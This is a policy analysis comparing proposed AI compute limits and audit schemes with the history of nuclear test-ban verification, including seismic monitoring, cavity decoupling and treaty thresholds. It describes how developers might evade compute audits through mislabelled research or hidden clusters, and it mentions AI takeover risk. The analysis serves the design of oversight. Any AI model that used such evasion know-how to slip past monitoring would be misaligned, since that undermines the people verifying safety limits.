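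The MIRI draft suggests several conditions for lifting its restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the field's problems, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous models, as well as a cautious, globally monitored project to do the development. Monitoring is part of the last condition, but better monitoring wouldn't satisfy the others.

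Lowering the limit is easier. When delay would pose a security risk, the director-general of the draft's technical body can change a threshold immediately for thirty days. The United States and China must both agree to keep the change after that. Either government could also veto a permanent increase, keeping the limit low for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preserving its lead.

A ceiling tied to monitoring has an advantage here because a trial can test whether monitors find the clusters, whereas experts could argue for decades about whether an alignment method would work on a superintelligence that nobody has built. A standard of provable safety might never be met, which would make a conditional limit permanent. MIRI would accept a very long halt, and it thinks governments should prepare for one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. But someone who expects an agreement to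 collapse after ten or twenty years has reason to worry about a condition that may take longer to satisfy.

A ceiling could instead rise over time. One version sets two thresholds. Inspectors must oversee runs above the lower one, and runs above the higher one are forbidden by default. Both thresholds rise slightly every day on a published schedule to avoid a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. When researchers discover a more efficient way to train, an international board of experts can quickly vote to lower both. A run above the higher threshold could still go ahead if a supermajority of the board were persuaded it was safe and every party to the agreement consented.

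The schedule would be easy to administer, but its effect depends heavily on how far the board corrects for better algorithms. A rise of 0.1% a day comes to about 44% a year. If algorithms became three times as efficient that year and the board did nothing, a run at the new ceiling would achieve as much as a run at 4.3 times the old ceiling with the old algorithms. If the board corrected fully, the ceiling would fall by about half in FLOP, but the capability it allowed would still rise as if computation had grown by 44% and algorithms had stayed the same. The daily increase isn't tied to safety or monitoring, so justifying it requires some independent reason to think that gradual progress is safe. It would at least give developers and inspectors time to notice problems between small steps.

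### Limits that nobody can check

The usual reply is that a limit protects no one if nobody can check compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who support a strict limit, warn that unenforced rules go ignored and that enforcement without verification invites secret violations. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if hidden facilities can't be found, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

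A limit that monitors can't fully check would still constrain some developers. Suppose monitors can reliably find clusters of more than 1,000 H100s but nothing smaller. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a developer with a cluster just below that size could secretly train a model with about 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is a serious violation, but without the ceiling the same developer could use every chip it owned. The limit would also bind companies that obey the law and any whose data centres are too large to hide.

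The reply also doesn't show that a higher ceiling would be safer. Raising it to 10^25, to match what the governments could check, would let everyone else train at the same scale as the secret cluster without shutting that cluster down. This would remove the cheat's advantage, so a government that mainly feared falling behind might accept it. But a government that thought a 10^25 model could cause a catastrophe shouldn't, because it would face that risk from many legal models instead of one secret one.

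The reply is much stronger when the dangerous amount of computation is very small. Another commenter on MIRI's essay argued that enforceability should be a central consideration, because it might be possible to build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. Governments couldn't realistically police that, so the commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on their doing so. Better algorithms could lower the dangerous amount. If efficiency tripled every year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to keep the same capability out of reach. By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen unmonitored chips could then exceed that ceiling in about a week.

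This is why their draft restricts research as well as training. If fewer people look for better algorithms, the dangerous amount of computation should fall more slowly, and the ceiling can stay at a level where monitors have some chance of enforcing it. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect forbidden research, which they estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do.

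## The case for lowering the limit as detection improves: nuclear test bans

MIRI would ban training runs that monitors might well miss. In 1960, American negotiators took the opposite approach to nuclear weapons tests, proposing to ban only those that monitors could catch and to extend the ban to smaller tests as monitoring improved. Under their rule, better detection lowers the limit, whereas it would raise a limit on AI training that is tied to what monitors can check.

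A treaty that bans only detectable tests is attractive because both sides have to stop them, so an honest government gives up nothing that a cheat could keep. If the treaty also banned tests that monitors can't detect, the honest side would stop those too while the dishonest side carried on.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record the waves. Their strength gives the event's magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means waves ten times larger. To get from magnitude to yield, which is the energy of the explosion in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT, seismologists fit a formula to explosions of known size:

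magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants a and b depend on the rock, and early estimates of them were poor. Richards and Zavales (1996) trace how the estimates changed in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. In 1959, Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, apparently used 3.9 and 2/3, which makes magnitude 4.75 equivalent to about 19 kilotons. Later work on tests in Nevada gave 3.92 and 0.81, which lowers that to about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the constants turned out to be 4.45 and 0.75, so magnitude 4.75 corresponded to only 2.5 kilotons.

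*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the Soviet site transmits it strongly.

Small tests were hard to identify because small earthquakes are common. About ten a day produce waves as large as those from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957 and the first fully contained underground. In 1958, experts accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves down. But wind, ocean waves and traffic also shake the instruments, and this noise can hide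 the first movement in a weak signal.

### The offer of February 1960

Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and recommended a monitoring network of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. They expected it to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Within months, American scientists concluded from new tests in Nevada that the network would reach this standard only at about 20 kilotons. Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, but Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero.

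President Dwight Eisenhower responded by offering to ban the tests that monitors could already check. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* (1959), sent in April, he proposed first banning tests in the atmosphere up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, a step that would need no automatic on-site inspections. In a second letter (1959), sent in May, he proposed extending the ban as quickly as the two sides could agree on controls. Khrushchev rejected the April offer because it would let the United States go on testing underground and in space.

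On February 11, 1960, Eisenhower added the larger underground tests to his proposed ban. He offered to end all tests beneath the earth's surface "which can be monitored" and proposed joint research to extend the ban to the rest (*The President's News Conference*, 1960). The American threshold was seismic magnitude 4.75, which the government's experts took to mean 19 or 20 kilotons.

A draft instruction to the American negotiators from that January, published in the State Department's records as *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals* (1960), contains the rule almost in full. The treaty "should provide for lowering threshold as system capabilities are improved", and the joint research could include nuclear explosions to test the instruments. The draft mentions "lowering [or eliminating]" the threshold. According to a footnote, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the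 American weapons programme, wanted to delete "or eliminating".

The draft also tied the number of inspections to what the network detected. Inspectors would visit 20% of the events above the threshold that the network couldn't identify. If the two sides couldn't agree on how to identify earthquakes, inspectors would instead visit 10% of all the events the network located. Either formula would mean ten to twenty visits a year in the Soviet Union. Under the first, better instruments would automatically reduce the number of visits, because fewer events would remain unidentified.

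According to Keeny's *Memorandum for the Record*, the Defense Department disliked introducing a threshold so early and wanted to wait until the Soviet Union had clearly refused either the American inspection criteria or a treaty limited to atmospheric tests.

In March, Soviet negotiators accepted the threshold of 4.75, but only if everyone also refrained from smaller tests. This would have added an unverified ban below the verified one, which the January draft had ruled out. The US government's *Draft Paper with Eisenhower's Revisions* (1960) accepted a temporary pause in smaller tests, by separate declarations, as long as the joint research continued and nobody else seemed to be testing. Eisenhower would not commit beyond January 20, 1961, when his term ended. The Soviet side wanted a pause of four or five years, according to a newspaper report, *Bomb Ban Proposal “Very Encouraging”* (1960).

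The negotiators still hadn't agreed on the pause or the inspections when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing in September 1961, ending a moratorium of almost three years. The American weapons laboratories were poorly prepared. Their managers hadn't even been allowed to buy cable, because that might have looked like a plan to break the moratorium. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research for the new tests during the moratorium. This supports the American reluctance to rely on promises that nobody could check, although monitors had missed the preparation, and the 1960 threshold wouldn't have banned that either.

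By the later formulas, a limit of magnitude 4.75 would also have allowed U.S. tests of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but Soviet tests of only 2.5 kilotons in Kazakhstan. Neither government knew this when the Soviet negotiators accepted the limit.

### Muffled explosions and the number of inspections

In early 1959, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described a way to hide a nuclear test. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back instead of crushing or cracking, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

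When Bethe and Latter presented the theory in Geneva, the Soviet scientists accepted it but said that nobody had shown it could work in practice. Their government was outraged that a country supposedly serious about a treaty was working out how to evade it. Small experiments with chemical explosives generally supported the theory, though they found a factor below 300. The Office of Technology Assessment later put the factor at about 70 for low-frequency waves and between 7 and 10 for high-frequency ones.

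Digging the cavity would be difficult. In 1962, American engineers planned one for an explosion of just 0.1 kilotons and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965, they had spent more than that and hadn't started construction, even though they had no need to keep the project secret.

Other research was making monitoring look easier. By the summer of 1962, American scientists had cut their estimate of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40. They now expected the network to leave only 10 to 15 events of that size unidentified. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), written in December 1962, President John F. Kennedy said that the United States had also reduced the number of inspections it asked for, from between twelve and twenty a year to between eight and ten. Khrushchev, who was offering two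 or three, replied that he considered inspection unnecessary and had offered it only to get an agreement.

By April 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year, and the United States and Britain wanted seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, gave those figures in a joint letter to Khrushchev (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963) and suggested a quota covering several years. A press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963), put the quota at thirty inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that both sides' numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, which seismological evidence could not settle. The governments also still disagreed about how inspectors would work.

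The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963, and it took effect on October 10. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It contains no verification system, because each country could watch for such tests with its own equipment.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development. It banned the tests that monitors could detect, so the nuclear powers moved their testing underground, where monitors couldn't detect it well enough to verify a ban. They carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

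The pessimism about monitoring also turned out to be wrong. In the early 1960s, seismologists found that when an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the earth's interior, the explosion produces much weaker waves along the surface. This difference distinguished explosions from earthquakes far more reliably than the direction of the first movement, but it was discovered too late for the negotiations. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, even without the Geneva network, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. If governments had built the network, they could have monitored events about ten times weaker than that standard required.

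### The 150-kiloton limit and the accusations of cheating

The next limit had little to do with detection. In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls the negotiations as a member of the Soviet delegation. The negotiators finished the text in about three weeks but left the yield limit blank. A former deputy to Henry Kissinger later told Timerbaev that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons, and that Kissinger had agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister and then had Nixon propose 150 at the summit. Timerbaev wasn't present and can't vouch for every detail, but he thinks the account is fairly reliable. By 1974, both countries had essentially finished developing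 their largest warheads and had much less need for very large tests.

An explosion at the 150-kiloton limit was too large to mistake for an earthquake, but monitors now had to measure the yield as well as detect the test, and the different geology of the Nevada and Kazakhstan sites made this difficult. By the formulas that Richards and Zavales cite, a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. Someone who applied the Nevada formula without a correction would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty by testing at three times the limit. Analysts could correct for the geology, but without independently measured explosions at the Soviet site they couldn't be sure how large the correction should be.

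The estimates also had random error. In the 1980s, the US government commonly described them as accurate to within a factor of two. For a test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, 95% of such estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half would be above the limit.

In 1987, the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit, and the office concluded that the pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance. A 1988 rebuttal on the website of the Federation of American Scientists cites this study and calls the administration's claim "demonstrably false". That is too strong, because a 160-kiloton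 test could easily have produced measurements consistent with compliance.

Large violations would have been much riskier. With the same random error and no bias, the estimate for a 300-kiloton test would be 150 kilotons or less only about one time in forty. The chance that two such tests would both look legal is about one in 1,600. A government can't control whether an estimate comes out too high or too low, so a wide margin of error gives it much less room to cheat than the size of the margin suggests.

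The dispute also helped delay the exchange of data that could have settled it. Under the treaty's original protocol, the two countries would exchange geological information and the yields of two past explosions for each distinct testing area only after ratifying the treaty. The US Senate withheld its consent, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. Many experts also doubted the value of the exchange, because the protocol gave neither side an independent way to confirm the other's figures.

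On-site measurement broke the deadlock. Technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the explosion's shock wave crushes and short-circuits it from the bottom up. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield, to within a factor of about 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The two governments tried such measurements together in the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the experiments' success led to ratification on December 11, 1990. The verification protocol, summarized in the Center's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), provides for seismic and cable measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspections of those above 35. As in MIRI's draft for AI, monitoring starts well below the limit.

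### What monitors could verify in 1988

While the limit stayed at 150 kilotons, monitors had become able to detect and identify much smaller tests. The Office of Technology Assessment judged what they could do against a Soviet government determined to cheat:

| Yield of the test | What monitors would need | Judgment in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union, with satellites and other national means | High confidence, with no credible way to evade detection |
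| Between 1–2 and 10 kilotons | Stations throughout the Soviet Union, rules for large industrial explosions and limits on the use of cavities | Most experts thought a limit of about 5 kilotons feasible |
| Below 1–2 kilotons | An extensive network inside the country and better methods of identification | No convincing evidence that monitors could identify muffled tests |
| Any yield | More than seismology can provide | Acceptable only if the benefits outweigh the tests that monitors might miss |

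Most of these judgments depended on the possibility of evasion. If no one tried to hide a test, stations outside the Soviet Union could have identified explosions of about 1 kiloton. But a country that wanted to cheat might muffle a small bomb in a cavity and set off a large mining explosion at the same moment, so that the mining explosion would seem to explain the remaining signal. Above 10 kilotons, the cavity would be too large to build in secret.

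The study sets out a "phased approach" that closely resembles the 1960 proposal. The two countries would start by banning tests above 10 kilotons while building a network designed to monitor down to 1 or 2 kilotons. After running the network for some years, they would know how well seismic waves travelled through Soviet rock and how much noise the stations picked up. If a lower limit proved verifiable, they would adopt it and keep reviewing it. A 1988 statement on the Federation of American Scientists' website used the finding about 10 kilotons to argue for lowering the threshold immediately.

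The Office of Technology Assessment presented the phased approach as the most that seismology could support, and left the choice of limit to politicians. They might want a lower limit if they thought small violations were unimportant, or a higher limit to allow certain tests.

### A ban with no threshold

Governments eventually skipped the intermediate limits. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It sets no minimum size, so it bans even explosions too small for any network to detect.

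Critics had attacked this idea for years. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can rule out every very small explosion. In *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1982), the seismologists Sykes and Evernden argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even against extreme attempts at evasion. The two sides disagreed less about seismology than about how much certainty a treaty needs. Another Livermore paper, *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, leaves the acceptable level of risk to political and military judgment.

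Monitoring has improved since then. The treaty's main network has fifty stations and can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. That magnitude corresponds to about 0.15 kilotons under the Nevada formula, if the formula holds for explosions so small. Van der Vink, who directed the 1988 study, later estimated the number of problem events at fewer than about one a year, few enough for inspectors to visit.

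The treaty still isn't in force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, China and Russia, according to Wikipedia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Better detection made a stricter ban possible to enforce, but it didn't ensure that governments would support one.

### Dangerous training runs below the detection floor

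For AI, the rule would set a high limit at first and lower it as detection improves. Suppose monitors can find any hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s within a year, which Scher and colleagues would probably consider fairly easy. At 40% utilisation, that cluster performs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a year, so governments would ban training runs above roughly 10^26 FLOP. If monitors became able to find clusters of 100 chips, governments could lower the limit to about 10^24 FLOP. Until then, they would permit runs a hundred times larger than MIRI would allow.

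Nuclear negotiators faced a milder form of this problem. In 1962, a Pentagon panel under Paul Nitze warned that the Soviet Union could learn most of the important principles of weapons development from tests too small for the proposed network to detect. But weapons designers usually need a series of tests, and each one gives monitors another chance to catch them. An AI developer might need only one successful run, and could then copy the model as often as it liked.

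A kiloton also does the same damage every year, whereas a FLOP achieves more as algorithms improve. In the opening example, monitors took two years to lower the detection floor tenfold. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer would need only a ninth as much computation for the same result after those two years, so lowering the ceiling tenfold would barely offset the improvement.

The commenter on MIRI's essay who wanted a plan that didn't rely on unenforceable limits was applying the 1960 argument to AI. Nuclear negotiators could accept leaving small tests legal because both sides already had large arsenals. But if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, leaving training runs of that size legal would expose everyone to the danger.

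Governments should consider every means of detection before deciding that they can't enforce a less extreme limit. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismologists to get help from satellites, air samples, intercepted messages, defectors and leaks. Eighty chips in a warehouse might not show up in satellite images or electricity records, but someone who runs them might reveal that they exist.

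## The case for monitoring first and limits afterwards

In 1960, American and Soviet negotiators tried to agree on a limit on nuclear tests and a system for monitoring it at the same time, and their disagreement about inspections delayed the limit. Some people working on AI would start monitoring first, while companies can still train whatever they like, because limits are easier to agree on once everyone can see how the others are using their chips.

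The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, wants slower development as soon as possible and sees audited reports from companies as the first step. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes an agreement in which governments would warn each other about large training runs but accept no limit on their size.

### What companies would log and publish

The AI Futures Project calls its scheme verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland argued for it on November 10, 2026. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how it might work.

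Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). For a research job, the entry would include the owner, the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. When the company runs a model for a customer, the entry would include the model, the account, the number of tokens and whether the output will feed into training. It would also include the transcript, unless the customer has a contract under which the company keeps no data.

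The company then converts its chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Capabilities research includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, as research on following instructions does. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little. They point out that the most robust definition would cover all the work an AI company does, but they want to leave companies some computing power for safety research and for serving customers.

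Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and a list of discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe about thirty projects it had classed as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. False reports should carry legal liability, perhaps through the company's financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen expect that executives who might be liable for the figures would check their staff more closely.

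### What auditors would have to catch

Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using chips they can't see. A company could cheat by labelling capabilities research as something else, or by doing it on chips outside the audit. Dean and Larsen worry about both partly because neither requires a deliberate lie. Staff who have to meet a target can gradually start labelling work too generously.

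Lifland explains that even a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model for its own research would need this full account. Auditors would have to check that none of the company's internal chips were running the model, that the copies serving customers weren't doing research for the company, and that the company wasn't using a rival's newer model instead. Rules about safeguards raise the same difficulty. A regulator has to be able to stop a company that hasn't installed them, and a ban on training does little if the company has data centres the regulator doesn't know about.

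Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method of logging and auditing could withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. With extra measures, they estimate that auditors could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead them. They reached this estimate by working through possible attacks, and a trial against people paid to cheat might produce a different figure.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the limit. If the figure means 6% of all the company's computing, a company with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 6,000. At 40% utilisation, those chips perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, or seventy times MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for a single run. Audits this coarse couldn't enforce that ceiling, but they could show whether a company had cut its research by two-thirds, which is closer to what the AI Futures Project has in mind.

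### From disclosure to a cap on research

Dean and Larsen illustrate the cut with an imaginary company:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the company's capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed computing goes to customers, so the company can still earn money from it.

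How much the cut would slow progress depends on how far researchers rely on computing to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If labour stayed the same, a cut from 66% to 20% would slow progress to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58%, of its former rate. The real reduction would probably be larger, because AI agents now do much of the labour and would have to share the restricted chips. If labour fell by the same proportion as computing, progress would drop to 30% of its former rate. A company that reported 20% but used 26%, an error of six percentage points, would do research about an eighth faster than at 20% if labour stayed the same.

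In the version on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress as AI systems improve AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to put Plan A or MIRI's proposed halt into effect.

A cap on shares of computing also loosens as companies buy more chips, so regulators would have to keep tightening it. If the imaginary company doubled its computing every year, 20% of its computing would equal 66% of the original amount in less than two years. Lifland and colleagues would adjust the shares based on tests of what the models can do. They suggest starting with at least 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code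 and results from the safety share, so disguising capabilities research as safety work would mean giving it to competitors.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would have companies move resources away from automated AI research only after that research passed a threshold for severe risk. Disclosures fit this proposal well because auditors could start immediately and the cap might never apply.

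One economic model suggests that a cap on capabilities research may add little. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares moving computing to safety research from customers alone with moving it from capabilities research too. If development at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing from customers, mostly early on, would lower the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. If this is right, auditors could concentrate on verifying that safety research gets a minimum amount of computing. But the result depends on how much an extra hour of safety computing reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

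### Software overhang

Lifland thinks delaying large training runs would work much less well than auditing research, because a delay creates software overhang, meaning improvements that accumulate unused. A company that can't start a large run can still use its researchers and chips for thousands of small experiments. Before a regulator approves the next run, spies could also steal the new algorithms for a developer that isn't subject to the delay.

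A cap on research computing would shrink the jump when training resumes. If the cap slowed progress in algorithms to 58% of the historical rate, a three-year delay would make each operation worth about 7 times as much, instead of 27 times. Inspectors would still face a large jump, but they would have a better chance of coping with it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives some reason to expect less overhang. In its model, investment in computing drives progress in algorithms, so slowing that investment also slows algorithmic progress. The paper offers limited experimental evidence for this. However, the model excludes the possibility that many supporters of a slowdown fear most, which is that AI systems could keep improving software rapidly without more computing.

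It is also unclear whether a lab that stopped making its training runs larger would catch up once it resumed, or continue at its old pace from where it had stopped. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses this question. If the lab continued at its old pace, the delay would push back its later, larger runs too.

Some researchers would restrict how new models are used, rather than how much computing goes to research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) considers making companies wait some months before using a new model for AI research. Lifland and Dean slightly prefer a cap on computing but would ideally have both, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has better long-term effects.

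### Warning without a limit

Audits of American companies might satisfy American regulators, but the Chinese government has little reason to trust them. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that material in a country's civilian nuclear programme isn't going into weapons. In the second, rival governments check each other under arms control treaties. Company disclosures mostly provide the first kind of verification, but an agreement between the United States and China needs the second.

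Daley says that even if neither country would accept a limit, such an agreement could provide reciprocal warning. Each country would declare any training run above a set number of operations before it began and let monitors follow it. Developers could make declared runs as large as they liked, but failing to declare a run above the threshold would be a violation.

National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if they didn't match. The regime would have to work quickly because, as Daley points out, finding a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model would come too late to serve as a warning.

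Governments might want this because a country that knows what its rival is training doesn't have to prepare for everything the rival might be training. But the bargain works only if both sides expect development to continue and neither thinks a small lead would last. A country that expected a lead in AI to give it permanent dominance would gain more from secrecy, and Daley concedes that it would have no reason to join.

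### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Monitoring a rival also means learning its secrets. Inspectors who check the size of a training run might learn how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, which data centres do military work and how a leading company trains its models. Daley takes this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare.

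Let T be the least access that would reassure the monitoring country, and S the most that the monitored country can safely grant. An agreement is possible only if

T ≤ S

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) explains how new technology can change both sides of this inequality. A satellite that can spot smaller data centres lowers T without requiring anything from the monitored country, since rivals use satellites to spy on each other anyway. Equipment that can be shown to record only what the treaty requires raises S. Technology that makes hiding easier raises T, because monitors need more access to reach the same confidence.

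AI can lower T and S together. Better software lowers T by letting monitors recognise a forbidden run from fewer records, but it also lowers S by letting them infer more from the records they have. Even a series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the data until it had better software to analyse it. If S falls further than T, better monitoring makes a previously possible agreement impossible.

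Daley thinks domestic politics would make this worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. In the test-ban debate, opponents made similar use of the possibility that underground cavities could muffle nuclear tests. The problem was real, but they could cite the conditions most favourable to cheating and call any remaining risk unacceptable.

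Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitored country can verify exactly what the equipment collects, keeps and passes on. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for equipment that produces a report in an agreed format and reveals nothing else. He thinks it is unproven that any such system could withstand a hostile state. He also wants both countries to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. The scientists who did this for the nuclear test ban took two decades, which he thinks is far too long for AI.

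In one respect, it may be harder to persuade countries to accept reciprocal warning than a limit. A country that exposes its secrets under Daley's agreement gets only information in return, whereas a limit would restrain its rival, and the country that is ahead has more to reveal.

### Training in the meantime

If monitoring comes first, there is no guarantee of restraint while engineers build the system. Companies could publish accurate disclosures every two weeks and still train a dangerous model. The disclosures would help outsiders anticipate the danger but wouldn't give anyone the power to stop the training.

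Supporters of a halt can answer that stopping requires much less monitoring than slowing down. MIRI's draft would require chips that monitors can't check to be powered off, so a halt could begin before better monitoring tools existed. Lifland and colleagues partly agree. They think the US government could make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation". Their simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies might have to use all their computing to serve customers. During such a pause, auditors wouldn't have to separate permitted research from forbidden research, but they would still have to look for hidden chips.

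In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects that a country could halt development and later resume in a worse position. He prefers controlling the pace, and warns that if nobody now works out how to enforce this, policymakers will eventually adopt a flawed version. Panda and McKeon also recommend doing the technical work before a political opening appears, although they think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

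The downside of monitoring first depends largely on whether any government is willing to order a halt to training. If none is, starting with company disclosures loses little time, and auditors could later use the same records to check compliance with a halt. If one is, training continues without limits while that government perfects the audits, and at the historical rate algorithms improve by almost 10% each month.

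## Whether better detection justifies a higher or a lower limit

The 1960 nuclear test proposal and a monitoring-linked ceiling limit different things, so one agreement could contain both, even though they look like opposite rules.

The 1960 threshold applied to explosions, which were also what monitors looked for. Smaller tests stayed legal only because nobody could reliably detect them, so each improvement in the instruments weakened the case for allowing them.

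With AI, monitors search for hidden clusters, which are illegal. The ceiling applies to runs at declared sites, which are legal because inspectors can watch them. Better detection would make the ban on hidden clusters enforceable against smaller ones, as in 1960, but it doesn't follow that the ceiling on declared runs should fall too.

A later nuclear treaty, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, tied its limit more closely to monitoring. It covered explosions for purposes such as excavation and capped each one at 150 kilotons. But it allowed a group of explosions a higher combined yield, up to 1,500 kilotons, if the other side could identify and measure each one.

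How better detection of hidden clusters should affect the limit at declared sites depends on how legal training changes what a hidden cluster can do. The formal conditions below are this reference's own analysis, and the figures in the examples are invented except where the text names a source.

### How legal training helps a hidden cluster

Someone cheating with a small cluster can build on the work of legal developers. They can steal a legal model's weights and continue training from there, train their own model on a legal model's outputs (distillation), or copy methods that legal developers have discovered. All of these save computation, and they save more when the legal models are better. Raising the limit therefore makes smaller hidden clusters dangerous.

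Let C be the ceiling in FLOP and d the detection floor. Let h(C) be the size of the smallest hidden cluster that could produce a dangerous system when legal developers may train up to C. Monitors have to be able to find every dangerous cluster, so

d ≤ h(C)

Since h falls as C rises, a lower d permits a higher C. This logic is coherent, and a ceiling tied to monitoring depends on it.

How much higher C can go depends on how steeply h falls. A simple assumption is that h is proportional to 1/C^k for some number k. If k is 1, as the opening example assumed, making the detection floor ten times smaller allows a ceiling ten times higher. If k is 2, the same improvement allows a ceiling only about three times higher, and if k is ½, it allows one a hundred times higher.

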